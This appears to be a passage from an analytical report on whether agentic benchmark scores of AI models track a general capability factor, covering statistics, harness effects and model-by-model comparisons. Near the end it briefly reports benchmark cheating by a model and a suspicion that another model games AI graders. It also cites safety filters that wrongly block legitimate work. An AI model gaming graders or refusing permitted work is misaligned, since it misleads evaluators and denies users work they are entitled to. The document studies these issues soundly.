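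The observed correlation of 0.09 among the six strongest models is too imprecise to show whether the factor disappears among similar models. Their AgentHop scores have about 0.32 times the spread of the full set, so the range restriction formula predicts a correlation of about 0.30. With only six models, the interval around the observed value runs from −0.78 to 0.84, which is compatible with ordinary range restriction, no relationship, or a strong one.

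Other recent results are just as uncertain. Krakauer reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro and suggests that coding ability and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. Nine models have complete scores on his six main benchmarks. If the correlation is based on about that many models, its 95% confidence interval is −0.64 to 0.69.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of a change in a company. Across 12 models, ranks on the benchmark correlated at 0.92 with ranks on real changes, but the correlation fell to 0.73 without two changes at American banks. The models ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes had almost the same score. A general ranking by users' votes, the successor to Chatbot Arena, put only 60% of model pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a poor result for a general measure, but it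 covers just 11 models.

### Telling the causes of a low correlation apart

A low correlation among similar models can come from range restriction, saturation, measurement noise or real specialisation. Researchers can distinguish these causes by examining the individual scores, if there are enough of them, but not from the correlation alone.

Range restriction alone does not change the line that predicts agentic scores from general scores, or the scatter around that line. If two standardized tests correlate at 0.90, the scatter has a standard deviation of √0.19 = 0.44. An analyst can fit the line to a wide range of models and then measure the scatter among the leading ones. If it is still about 0.44, the narrower range is enough to explain the lower correlation, but an increase to 0.7 would mean that something else has changed.

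Saturation, by contrast, reduces the scatter, because scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark. It also flattens the line. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) show bunching at both ends of the scale in mathematics tests, with weak models near zero on AIME, a set of competition problems, and strong models near 100% on MATH-500. To test whether a ceiling has weakened a correlation, researchers can give the same models harder questions of the same kind and see whether the correlation returns.

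Leading models can still be placed precisely despite saturation when many benchmarks are available. *The Price of Intelligence* found that the typical uncertainty in estimated capability was less than half as large for the strongest fifth of models as for the weakest fifth (0.084 against 0.187). Its authors expected otherwise, and they attribute the result to leading models having scores on more benchmarks.

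Noise matters more as the range of scores narrows, because its size stays the same while the real differences shrink. Suppose 5% of the variance on each of two tests is noise, and the tests otherwise measure exactly the same ability. They correlate at 0.95 in the full sample. If the standard deviation of the scores falls to 0.3 times its original value, the variance falls to 0.09 times its original value, and noise makes up 56% of it. The two tests then correlate at only 0.44, even though no model is specialised in either one.

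Repeated runs and extra questions can measure this noise. Suppose two models would get 80% and 78% on an unlimited supply of questions. A test of 500 questions puts them in the right order about 78% of the time, and two such tests agree on the order about 66% of the time. With 2,000 questions per test, agreement rises to 89%. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables, derives the general rule that disagreement between two tests falls exponentially as they get longer, at a rate set by the pair of models hardest to tell apart.

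The choice of questions adds little noise to AgentHop scores. The test's internal consistency is 0.997 over all 19 models, so only about 3% of the variance among the six strongest would come from the choice of questions. Rerunning the test can add more noise. Gemma 4 31B scored 65%, 59% and 58% in three runs, while the other two models that Park and colleagues reran varied by about two points.

Published agentic scores also depend on which harness each developer used. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates the part of a model's performance that persists across harnesses, then calculates the probability that one model is better than another. This probability shows how strong the evidence for a ranking is, since a model can rank above another when the probability that it is better is barely over 50%.

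If a model is specialised for agentic work, it should do better at that work than its general score predicts, and this residual should recur in another run, in another harness and on a different agentic benchmark. Claude's advantage in software has recurred over several generations, which meets part of this standard. A residual that appears on only one benchmark may come from that benchmark's peculiarities.

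Lin and Lin looked for something similar in 30 older model configurations, using tasks from BIG-bench. They removed the trend with general ability from the scores and tested whether tasks with similar descriptions still tended to correlate. Across 8,099 pairs of tasks, the association was 0.01, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.06. This is evidence against specialisation by subject among those models. But Lin and Lin note that tasks with different descriptions can draw on related abilities. The models also predate the specialised training that Krakauer says caused later differences.

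Testing all four explanations on current models would take several agentic and several non-agentic benchmarks, none of them close to saturation. Each model would need repeated runs in the same harness. The sample would need a wide range of models to fit the line and dozens of similar ones to measure the scatter around it. Existing tables fall well short of this. In *The Price of Intelligence*, the benchmarks cover such different sets of models that the correlations between residuals are too sparse for a factor analysis.

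### Confounder or capability

Controlling for size or date also narrows the range of scores, because it compares models as though they were equally large or equally new. Whether the adjustment makes the result more accurate depends on how size and date affect the scores.

Shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Age is a confounder here, so controlling for it rightly removes the correlation. Vocabulary and reading comprehension also correlate partly because of age, but in this case older children are better at language. Controlling for age therefore removes real differences in ability and leaves only those among children of the same age.

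Developers might improve programming and factual knowledge by unrelated methods, in which case newer models would be better at both without any shared capability. Alternatively, more parameters and better training might raise one general capability on which both depend. The correlation falls after adjustment in both cases, so the fall from 0.64 to 0.48 that Kearns found and the similar fall that Zhu found for release date do not distinguish between these explanations.

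In Kearns's structured model, a language model's parameter count affects its scores only through its capabilities. On that assumption, a real general capability should correlate with parameter count, so the correlation between his first factor and parameter count is no reason to call the factor illusory.

A more informative check is to compare how strongly size correlates with different tests. If size affects scores only through one factor, a test's correlation with log size should equal its loading multiplied by the factor's own correlation with log size. For Kearns's first factor, that correlation is √0.474 = 0.69, so a subtask with a loading of 0.8 should correlate with log size at 0.55. Under the same assumption, size could explain no more than 47% of the variation in any subtask. It explains 52% for the subtask on humorous misspellings, which hints that size also affects scores by a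 second route. The evidence is weak because the estimated factor scores contain error, and the first of five rotated factors is not quite the same as a general factor.

The right adjustment also depends on the purpose. Forecasts of how next year's models will do on agentic tasks should include the date trend, because those models will continue it. The trend doesn't help someone choosing between two models released in the same month, who needs to know what differences remain after adjusting for date.

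Developers could test the role of size in agentic performance more directly, because they control how their models are trained. They could train models of several sizes by the same method and models of one size by several methods, then run them all in the same harness. If a single capability lies behind the scores, a given gain in question answering should come with the same agentic gain, whether it results from size or from better training. If better training raised agentic scores much more than extra size did for the same gain in question answering, one factor would not be enough to explain the scores.

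## Programming ability as a possible link to agentic success

Better language models tend to write better programs, and many agentic benchmarks consist of programming tasks. This suggests that general capability raises programming skill, which in turn raises agentic success. Programming skill would then be a mediator, the statistical term for a variable through which one variable affects another. If programming is the only link, two models that program equally well should do equally well as agents, even if their general capability differs. Training that improves only a model's programming should also make it a better agent.

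Alternatively, a coding test may be just one more measure of the general factor. Coding and agentic scores would then correlate because both depend on general capability. Among models of equal general capability, those that code better would do no better on agentic tasks, and training that raised only the coding score would leave agentic scores unchanged.

Both accounts predict high correlations between all three scores. Telling them apart requires holding one score fixed or, better, changing one by training.

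### Partial correlations and measurement error

A partial correlation estimates how two scores would correlate among models with the same value of a third. The formula is the one used earlier to adjust correlations for release date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general and agentic scores correlate at 0.80, general and coding scores at 0.90, and coding and agentic scores at 0.85. With coding held fixed, the correlation between general and agentic scores is

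(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)) = 0.035 / 0.230 = 0.15

With the general score held fixed, the correlation between coding and agentic scores is

(0.85 − 0.90 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.80²)) = 0.13 / 0.262 = 0.50

Coding ability seems to mediate the link between general capability and agentic performance, since the general score adds little once the coding score is known. But both numerators are small differences between large numbers, so modest errors in those numbers can change the result completely.

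Suppose 15% of the variance in the general score is noise, while the coding score has none. Noise of this size multiplies the general score's correlations by √0.85. Removing it raises the correlation with agentic scores from 0.80 to 0.87, and the correlation with coding from 0.90 to 0.98. The partial correlations then reverse:

| Partial correlation | Scores as measured | Noise removed from the general score |
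|---|---|---|
| General and agentic, coding held fixed | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coding and agentic, general held fixed | 0.50 | 0.03 |

In this case the coding score seemed important only because it carried information about general capability that the noisy general score had missed. Noise in the coding score, by contrast, makes programming look less important than it is.

A noise share of 15% is not extreme, because anything specific to the chosen benchmarks counts as noise here. In the factor analysis by Maimon and colleagues, more than a third of the variance in MMLU scores was specific to MMLU. Small samples add uncertainty too. With 15 models, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.50 runs from about −0.04 to 0.81.

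Even accurate partial correlations would not show whether coding ability causes agentic success. A developer that trains a model on thousands of software tasks may raise its coding and agentic scores together, even if neither ability improves the other.

### The weight on HumanEval

The best-known statistical evidence for a programming link comes from Ruan and colleagues' predictions of agentic performance. Their curve uses three principal components, each a weighted sum of the seven standard benchmarks, so the weight of each benchmark in the prediction can be calculated. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had a large weight for both AgentBench and AgentBoard. MMLU also mattered for AgentBench, and GSM8K for AgentBoard. The third component, which they interpret as programming capability, allows the curve to weight programming separately from general capability.

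The tasks in *AgentBoard* (2024) involve simulated physical environments, games, websites and tools, so it is hard to attribute HumanEval's weight there to the agentic test being a programming test itself.

However, the seven weights are less informative than they look, because only three fitted numbers determine them and the samples were small. HumanEval was also the only programming test among the seven benchmarks, so it stood in for anything that set code-trained models apart.

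Ruan and colleagues also predicted scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, which involves no agents. They did this with and without prompts that showed the model how to reason step by step, and the weights on HumanEval and MMLU were much higher with those prompts. HumanEval may therefore partly measure the ability to carry out a sequence of steps, which both mathematics and agentic tasks require.

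Programming ability is hard to separate from general capability in Krakauer's results. In his five-benchmark table, HumanEval has a weight of 0.45 on PC-1, second only to MMLU's 0.46. With a first eigenvalue of 4.50, that weight corresponds to a loading of 0.45 × √4.50 = 0.95. PC-1 thus accounts for about 90% of the variance in HumanEval scores, although HumanEval is itself one of the five benchmarks used to compute PC-1. This leaves little independent variation in HumanEval scores for estimating a partial correlation.

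If his near-zero correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro were accurate, programming ability could not link general capability to agentic success, because it would be unrelated to general capability. But that correlation is based on very few models. Among the 19 models with complete scores on the five benchmarks, HumanEval and the original MMLU still correlated at 0.76 or more after he removed the release-date trend. This is much better evidence, and it suggests that programming ability and general knowledge are related.

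### Short programs and whole repositories

"Programming ability" can mean writing a ten-line function or finding a fault in a repository, a project's full collection of code files. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, compared such skills in ten base models. They correlated each base model's scores with the agentic scores of the version that its developer later released after further training. The rank correlations were:

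| Test of the base model | With later SWE-bench Verified | With later Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −0.39 | −0.57 |
| MBPP (simple Python functions) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| RepoBench (completing code that depends on other files) | 0.83 | 0.51 |

With ten models, the confidence interval for HumanEval's correlation of −0.39 is about −0.82 to 0.31, so the correlation may well be zero or weakly positive. RepoBench's interval, 0.42 to 0.96, is entirely above HumanEval's.

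Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results on short functions to range compression. The base models scored between 67% and 86% on MBPP, while their later SWE-bench Verified scores ran from 39% to 81%. RepoBench scores covered an even narrower range, from 73% to 83%, yet ranked the models best, so the kind of programming seems to matter as well as the spread of scores. HumanEval's large weight in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to current models.

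Knowing how to program is also not enough to act as an agent. Yu and colleagues ran six of the base models on SWE-bench Verified in an ordinary harness, and five solved none of the tasks. One of the five was DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose released version solves 80.6% of them. Base models often cannot produce commands in the format a harness requires.

To get around this, the researchers gave all ten base models the history of a successful run by a stronger agent, cut off just before the edit that solved the task. The share of tasks a base model could finish from there within 32 attempts correlated at 0.95 with the SWE-bench Verified score of its released version. This probe measures programming in the middle of an agentic task, so it cannot separate the two skills. But the result suggests that further training builds on abilities the base model already has.

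Another result from the same ten models counts against a link specific to programming. APTBench includes questions made from the runs of software agents and of research agents, which gather evidence to answer hard questions. The average score on the research questions correlated with later SWE-bench Verified scores at 0.90, and the average on the software questions at 0.88. If programming were the only link, the software questions should have predicted bug fixing better than the research questions did.

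In an audit, Yu and colleagues judged 133 of APTBench's 147 questions about handling errors invalid, mostly because the marked answer was wrong or was not the only correct one. Scores on these questions still correlated at 0.77 with later bug fixing, so a high correlation need not come from the skill a test is named after. General capability or model size could produce many of these correlations, and Yu and colleagues did not adjust for either.

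### The skills in PACE's proxy tests

PACE, the method that predicts agentic scores from 100 selected items, offers another view of which skills matter. Song and colleagues labelled each source benchmark with the skills it requires, and one item can count towards several. The first row below shows what a random choice from their pool of nearly 60,000 items would give on average:

| Items selected for | Writing code | Planning | Interpreting images |
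|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| GAIA | 3 | 39 | 20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 11 | 65 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 22 | 27 | 25 |
| SWT-bench | 0 | 56 | 44 |

For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software, PACE selected fewer than half as many coding items as expected by chance. It selected no coding items for SWT-bench, where models write tests that expose bugs.

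Song and colleagues explain that most of their 14 models already handle code generation, so those items do little to distinguish better models from worse ones. An ability can be essential to a task and still predict nothing if every model in the sample has it, so the low counts are weak evidence against a programming link. This explanation may be incomplete, though, because the pool also contained 2,870 items from LiveCodeBench, which are harder than writing short functions. It would hold only if the models had mastered most of those too, or if contest problems require different skills from repairing software.

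SWE-bench Multimodal, the only target with more coding items than expected by chance, fits the second possibility. Twenty of its 22 coding items came from RepoBench, the benchmark family that best predicted bug fixing in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

### Agents that do other kinds of work

How much programming an agent needs depends on the job. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes agents in three domains. The software agent has only a command line, and must find the faulty code, edit it and make the project's tests pass. The research agent searches the web and cross-checks what it reads. The third agent uses applications to do tasks such as placing an order or updating a customer record. Only the first job consists mainly of programming. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component also suggested that agentic benchmarks don't form a single group.

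Customer-service tests suggest that general capability can help agents in ways other than improving their programming. In Haznitrama and colleagues' table, the customer-service test τ-Bench loaded on the general factor about as heavily as Terminal-Bench did, although talking to a customer while following a company's rules requires little programming. If general capability helped agents mainly by making them better programmers, τ-Bench should have loaded less heavily than Terminal-Bench.

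Programming ability can still matter for tasks unrelated to software when an agent acts by writing code. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), the agent writes Python instead of choosing one tool at a time, so it can combine several tools in a single step. A model that writes poor Python would then fail at non-software tasks.

The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Mistral, on examples of this format mixed with general conversation. On a separate set of tool-use tasks, the Mistral version beat open models of similar size and roughly matched some with 70 billion parameters, but the Llama-2 version did not improve. Training on code actions therefore doesn't reliably carry over to new tools, even with similar training data and models of the same size.

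### Code-trained models and their general siblings

Comparing CodeLlama with Llama 2 comes closer to an experiment, because Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 models further on code. *AgentBench* (2023) reports that CodeLlama did better than Llama 2 in tasks with a fairly fixed procedure, such as shopping on a website, but worse in a card game. The paper suggests that training on code may have harmed CodeLlama's general thinking.

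*AgentBoard* came to nearly the opposite conclusion about games. It reports that training on code improved results in games as well as in tool use, and suggests that code may strengthen agentic ability in general. However, the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama succeeded at only 2.8% of the easier game tasks and none of the harder ones. Any advantage in games must therefore have been mainly in partial progress. The two benchmarks also use different games, so both findings could be correct.

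Training on material other than code evidently also improved agents of that generation. Vicuna-13B, a version of Llama trained on user-shared conversations, beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on AgentBench and performed about as well as CodeLlama 34B.

Strong scores on short functions also did not guarantee success at longer programming tasks. *PyBench* (2024) lets a model run code, read the result and continue. Large CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder models struggled with its tasks despite performing well on HumanEval and MBPP, which test short functions.

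Newer pairs, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Codex, would test the idea better because both models are strong enough to complete real tasks. If programming ability contributes to agentic success in general, the Codex version should also outperform GPT-5.2 on web and office tasks. An improvement limited to software tasks would suggest only that training on software improves software work.

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) offers a rougher comparison, relating the share of code in a model's pretraining data, among other design choices, to benchmark scores across existing models. Models with more than about 20–25% code did better on HumanEval but worse on several tests of everyday reasoning and language, and a share of 15–25% seemed to balance the two. Programming ability can therefore rise while other abilities fall, even though they correlate strongly across models as a whole. The comparison doesn't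 include agentic tests, and developers who use more code may also differ in other ways.

### Training on one kind of task and testing on another

Training experiments avoid this problem because researchers can change the data and keep the model the same. If programming ability explains agentic success, practice in writing code should improve bug fixing. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), training on stand-alone programs transferred poorly to fixing issues in repositories. Training on writing documentation for code in a repository worked better. That task is simple but requires the model to navigate many files.

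Other changes to the training examples had large effects. Removing the steps in which the agent edited files sharply reduced bug-fixing performance, while longer examples improved it even when the amount of data stayed the same. The researchers tested on 50 easier SWE-bench tasks, where a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so only the larger differences are trustworthy. Those differences suggest that practice exploring and editing a repository matters more than practice writing code from scratch.

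The reverse experiment trains a model on non-software tasks and tests it on software. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, none of which was a software-engineering task. The model first imitated 3,000 successful runs by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, then practised with rewards based on the share of each task's requirements it met.

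The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3% after training. Across the 731 tasks, the trained model solved 77 that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If training had made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 10,000 times. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in individual attempts, but Ritchie and colleagues trained only one model once, and another training run might give a different result.

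The model also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. It repeated less of the information it had already read. Ritchie and colleagues believe the model learned from long office tasks to keep track of goals and check its work. If so, a model can improve as a software agent without learning more about software. But they did not compare training on office tasks with an equal amount of training on software tasks, which might have produced a larger gain.

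An experiment in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives some idea of how code contributes when it is only a tool for solving mathematical planning problems. The paper divides the improvement from agentic training into a part from using the code tool more often and a part from getting better results with the same amount of tool use. Across eleven families of problems, the share of attempts that used the tool rose from 50% to 79%, but most of the improvement came from better results. On routing problems, attempts that used code before training scored only 0.051, compared with 0.148 for all attempts, so simply writing code more often would not have helped there. The better results could reflect better code or a better understanding of the problem, and the calculation cannot separate the two.

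The office experiment has a similar ambiguity. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studies the same collection of tasks and reports that it includes terminals and file systems as well as office programs. A model may write short scripts to process a spreadsheet, so training that excludes software-engineering tasks may still involve writing code. Testing the model on RepoBench before and after the office training would help show whether its programming also improved.

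## Models whose agentic results depart from their general scores

If agentic skill is separate from general capability, some models' agentic scores should differ from what their general scores predict, and these gaps should recur across agentic tests and across a developer's successive models. Releases from 2025 and 2026 include many possible examples, but most of the gaps could also come from a different harness, a different effort setting or chance.

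### Calculating a residual

A residual is the gap between a model's actual and predicted scores. I​t counts as a departure here if it is more than about twice the benchmark's own error, since chance alone produces a residual larger than one standard error about a third of the time. Dividing the residual by the ECI's expected scatter makes benchmarks comparable, with μ as the predicted score and s as the benchmark's noise level:

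z = (actual score − μ) / (2s√(μ(1 − μ)))

METR's time horizon gives a worked agentic example, because Epoch AI has used the ECI to predict it. According to the news site Aigazine, the prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 2.6 hours. METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out. On a logarithmic scale the residual is

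log₂(4.82 / 2.6) = 0.89 doublings

The 95% interval is 3.49 doublings wide and spans 3.92 standard errors, so one standard error is 0.89 doublings, the same as the residual. At Epoch AI's rate of about five ECI points per doubling, the residual is about 4.5 points. A horizon almost twice as long as predicted does not count as a departure under this definition.

That calculation used METR's measurement error. Epoch's noise level s also includes real specialisation, so a small z doesn't show that a difference is due to chance. Sampling error is a better basis for judging that. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points.

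Scores near a benchmark's ceiling give less precise estimates of a model's ECI. *a benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

The ECI also absorbs part of any gap between a model's agentic results and what its ECI predicts, because the index includes agentic benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, among them Terminal-Bench 2.0, GDPval, OSWorld 2.0 and METR's horizons. Epoch uses each model's best result on each benchmark across effort settings, which hides differences in effort. It also favours models with more runs, since the best of four runs with the same true score averages about one standard error above that score.

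In the 2025 version of the index, noise alone would put about 60 of the 1,324 scores more than two standard errors from their predictions, so anyone who searches the table for surprising results will find some.

### Five pairs of models

When two models have the same general score, the difference between their agentic scores equals the difference between their residuals, so comparing them requires no fitted curve. Launch tables include several such pairs. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) collects developers' figures for December 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5* (2026) reproduces a table that OpenAI published in April, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists ECI values from the same week.

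For August, *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With Focus On Agentic AI* (The Free Press Journal) reports xAI's figures. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the September models itself. For November, *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* (Tabletowo) gives scores from OpenAI's launch. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the two leading models tied on the ECI.

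| Models and date | General scores | Agentic scores | Source of agentic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 / Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam 25.2% / 37.5% | SWE-bench Verified 80.9% / 76.2% | Each developer |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | ECI 157 / 156 | GDPval 67.3% / 80.3%; Terminal-Bench 2.0 68.5% / 69.4%; BrowseComp 85.9% / 79.3% | OpenAI's table |
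| Grok 4.6 / GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Artificial Analysis index 61 / 61 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 26% / about 34%; DeepSWE 65.9% / 73% | xAI's table |
| GPT-6 Astra / Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | ECI 166 / 164; Artificial Analysis index 53 / 53 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 59% / 52% | Artificial Analysis, its own runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra / Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Tied on the ECI | Agents' Last Exam 78.3% / 72.8%; FrontierCode 44.2% / 45.6% | OpenAI's table |

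Opus 4.5 led Gemini 3 Pro by 4.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. If the two results are independent, the standard error of that gap is 2.6 points, so the lead by itself could be luck. Opus 4.5 trailed by 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which is too large a gap to be luck on a test with thousands of questions. But Opus 4.5 also beat Gemini 3 Pro on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (37.6% against 31.1%), which are not agentic, so its advantage was not limited to agentic tests.

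Gemini 3.1 Pro is a clearer case. Its ECI was about the same as Opus 4.7's, but among agentic tests, it was 13 points behind on GDPval, level on Terminal-Bench and almost seven points ahead on BrowseComp, which tests web search.

Grok 4.6 shows a similar split. It scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on both software tests in the table, but Artificial Analysis found that it scored higher on the workflow test AutomationBench-AA, with 67% to Sol's 60%. xAI also reported that Grok 4.6 had the highest score of the models on its chart for GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval.

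For GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compiled results that it judged to come from comparable protocols:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (research workflows) | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| OSWorld 2 (operating a computer) | 72.6% | 72.9% |
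| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AA-Briefcase (multi-week office projects, Elo) | 1562 | 1662 |

Astra was well ahead in research workflows and automation, while Fable 5.1 was well ahead on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and on long office projects. On the office projects, a 100-point Elo lead means judges would prefer Fable 5.1's work about 64% of the time.

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 62% on AutomationBench-AA, two points above GPT-5.6 Sol. On the general index, Sol scored 47 and GLM-5.3 Flash scored 42, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. GLM-5.3 therefore probably did better at the business workflows in AutomationBench-AA than its general score would suggest, though the 42 is for Flash, a different version of the model.

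Open-weight models may also falsely appear to have an agentic weakness. Epoch AI cites some evidence that their developers optimise harder for well-known benchmarks, which would inflate the models' general scores and make ordinary performance on a new agentic test look weak by comparison.

### Harness and context management

The largest harness effect in these cases comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses a standard harness for every developer and a "provider adapter" harness, which for OpenAI's models uses the company's own features for managing long contexts. The GPT-6 Astra figures below appear in MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, and thezvi quotes the others from ARC Prize:

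| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |

Changing the harness added 30 to 43 points, while upgrading from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness added eight. On a benchmark as steep as the original ARC-AGI, a model would need about 18 more ECI points to rise from 54.9% to 98.2%, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If Sol ran with the adapter and GPT-6.2 Astra ran without it, the weaker model would score 28 points higher.

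The adapter also narrowed the gap between the two GPT-6.2 models from 15 points to less than two. This is partly because scores can't exceed 100%, but it may also be because the standard harness mainly tests how well a model keeps track of a long game by itself, which is arguably an agentic skill. If so, a harness that manages the context for the model removes a real difference between models along with the artificial ones.

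The harness mattered much less on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 59% in its general index and 56% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40% and 37%. Both models scored 3 points lower in Codex, so the gap between them stayed at 19 points, and an equal shift like this does not make a model's agentic results depart from its general scores.

Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark is less certain. It was seven points in Artificial Analysis's runs and two in Journal du Net's table, mostly because Fable's score differed by almost four points. Only Astra's 19-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly larger than this disagreement between sources, but Sol also had a lower general score.

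### Effort, early stopping and refusals

Changing a model's effort setting can alter its question-answering scores as much as its agentic ones. In Epoch AI's data from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 has four results on GPQA Diamond, ranging from 67% to 79%, and two on the programming test Aider Polyglot, 56% and 61%. If a general score comes from the highest setting and an agentic score from a lower one, the model will seem weak at agentic work.

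In the November comparison on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, OpenAI ran GPT-6.2 Astra at its "xhigh" setting and compared it with Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If more effort helps, the unequal settings favoured Fable, so they do not explain Astra's 5.5-point lead.

The same comparison left out nine of the 122 tasks for Fable 5.2 because a fallback model had answered them. Fable averaged 72.8% on the other 113. Its average over all 122 would be 67.4% if it had scored zero on the nine missing tasks, and 74.8% if it had scored full marks on them. Both are below Astra's 78.3%, so the missing tasks cannot account for the gap.

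Some models also end their work on a task sooner than others. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task on GDPval-AA, compared with 45 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. Astra scored six points higher than Sol on the general index but about 45 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA, so judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time.

Taking fewer turns does not always lower a model's score. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Astra's low GDPval result may therefore reflect when it stops revising a document more than a limit on what it can do. Testers could check this by telling it to keep checking and revising, then scoring the work again.

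Refusals are likely to lower agentic scores more than question-answering scores, because a safety filter can block any turn of a long task. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of turns and any block ends the attempt, a single question fails 1% of the time and a 60-turn task fails 45% of the time. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) relays Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. In this example, a reduction of that size would lower the 60-turn failure rate to 24% with no change in the model's ability.

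### Training for the test and cheating

A developer can raise a model's agentic score by training it on tasks like those in the benchmark. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's original tasks made this so easy that developers might do it by accident. Only 14 of the tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which frontier models improved during 2025, and METR had published their topics. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning tasks, which developers were already training models to do.

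The article's main case is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved almost 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks but none of the two- to four-hour ones. Its horizon was 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the article suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training for those. Chance is also a reasonable explanation. With its usual slope, METR's curve gives a model with that horizon a 28% success rate on a three-hour task. At that rate, the model would fail all six of a set of independent tasks about 14% of the time.

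Private questions make targeted training harder. TRT Haber reports that Artificial Analysis raised the private share of its index from 20% to 40% and then 45% while revising it in September. The gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra changed with each version:

| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

The shift may mean that Fable's lead depended on familiar public questions, but it could also be due entirely to the change in tests. Version 4.2 also dropped GPQA Diamond, and version 4.3 added new Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench tests, and Astra led on both. Because the tests changed, whether Astra's agentic results exceed its general score depends on which week's general score one uses.

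Targeted training does not always produce a broad advantage. xAI trained Grok 4.6 on many agentic tasks, including web development and computer-aided design, but the model trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on both software tests even though the two had the same general score.

Cheating can also inflate agentic scores, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. thezvi suspects a subtler problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, which he thinks is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, whether or not the user wanted it. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), however, people rated interactive 3D scenes built by the models, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an Elo score of 1318, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 1271. Producing what AI graders reward cannot explain that result, but the comparison covers only one kind of work.

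### Consistency across repeated runs

An agent that completes a task once may fail it on the next attempt. Consistency across attempts could be a separate part of agentic ability if it varies among models with equal accuracy, but it adds little to a general score if it improves only as fast as average accuracy.

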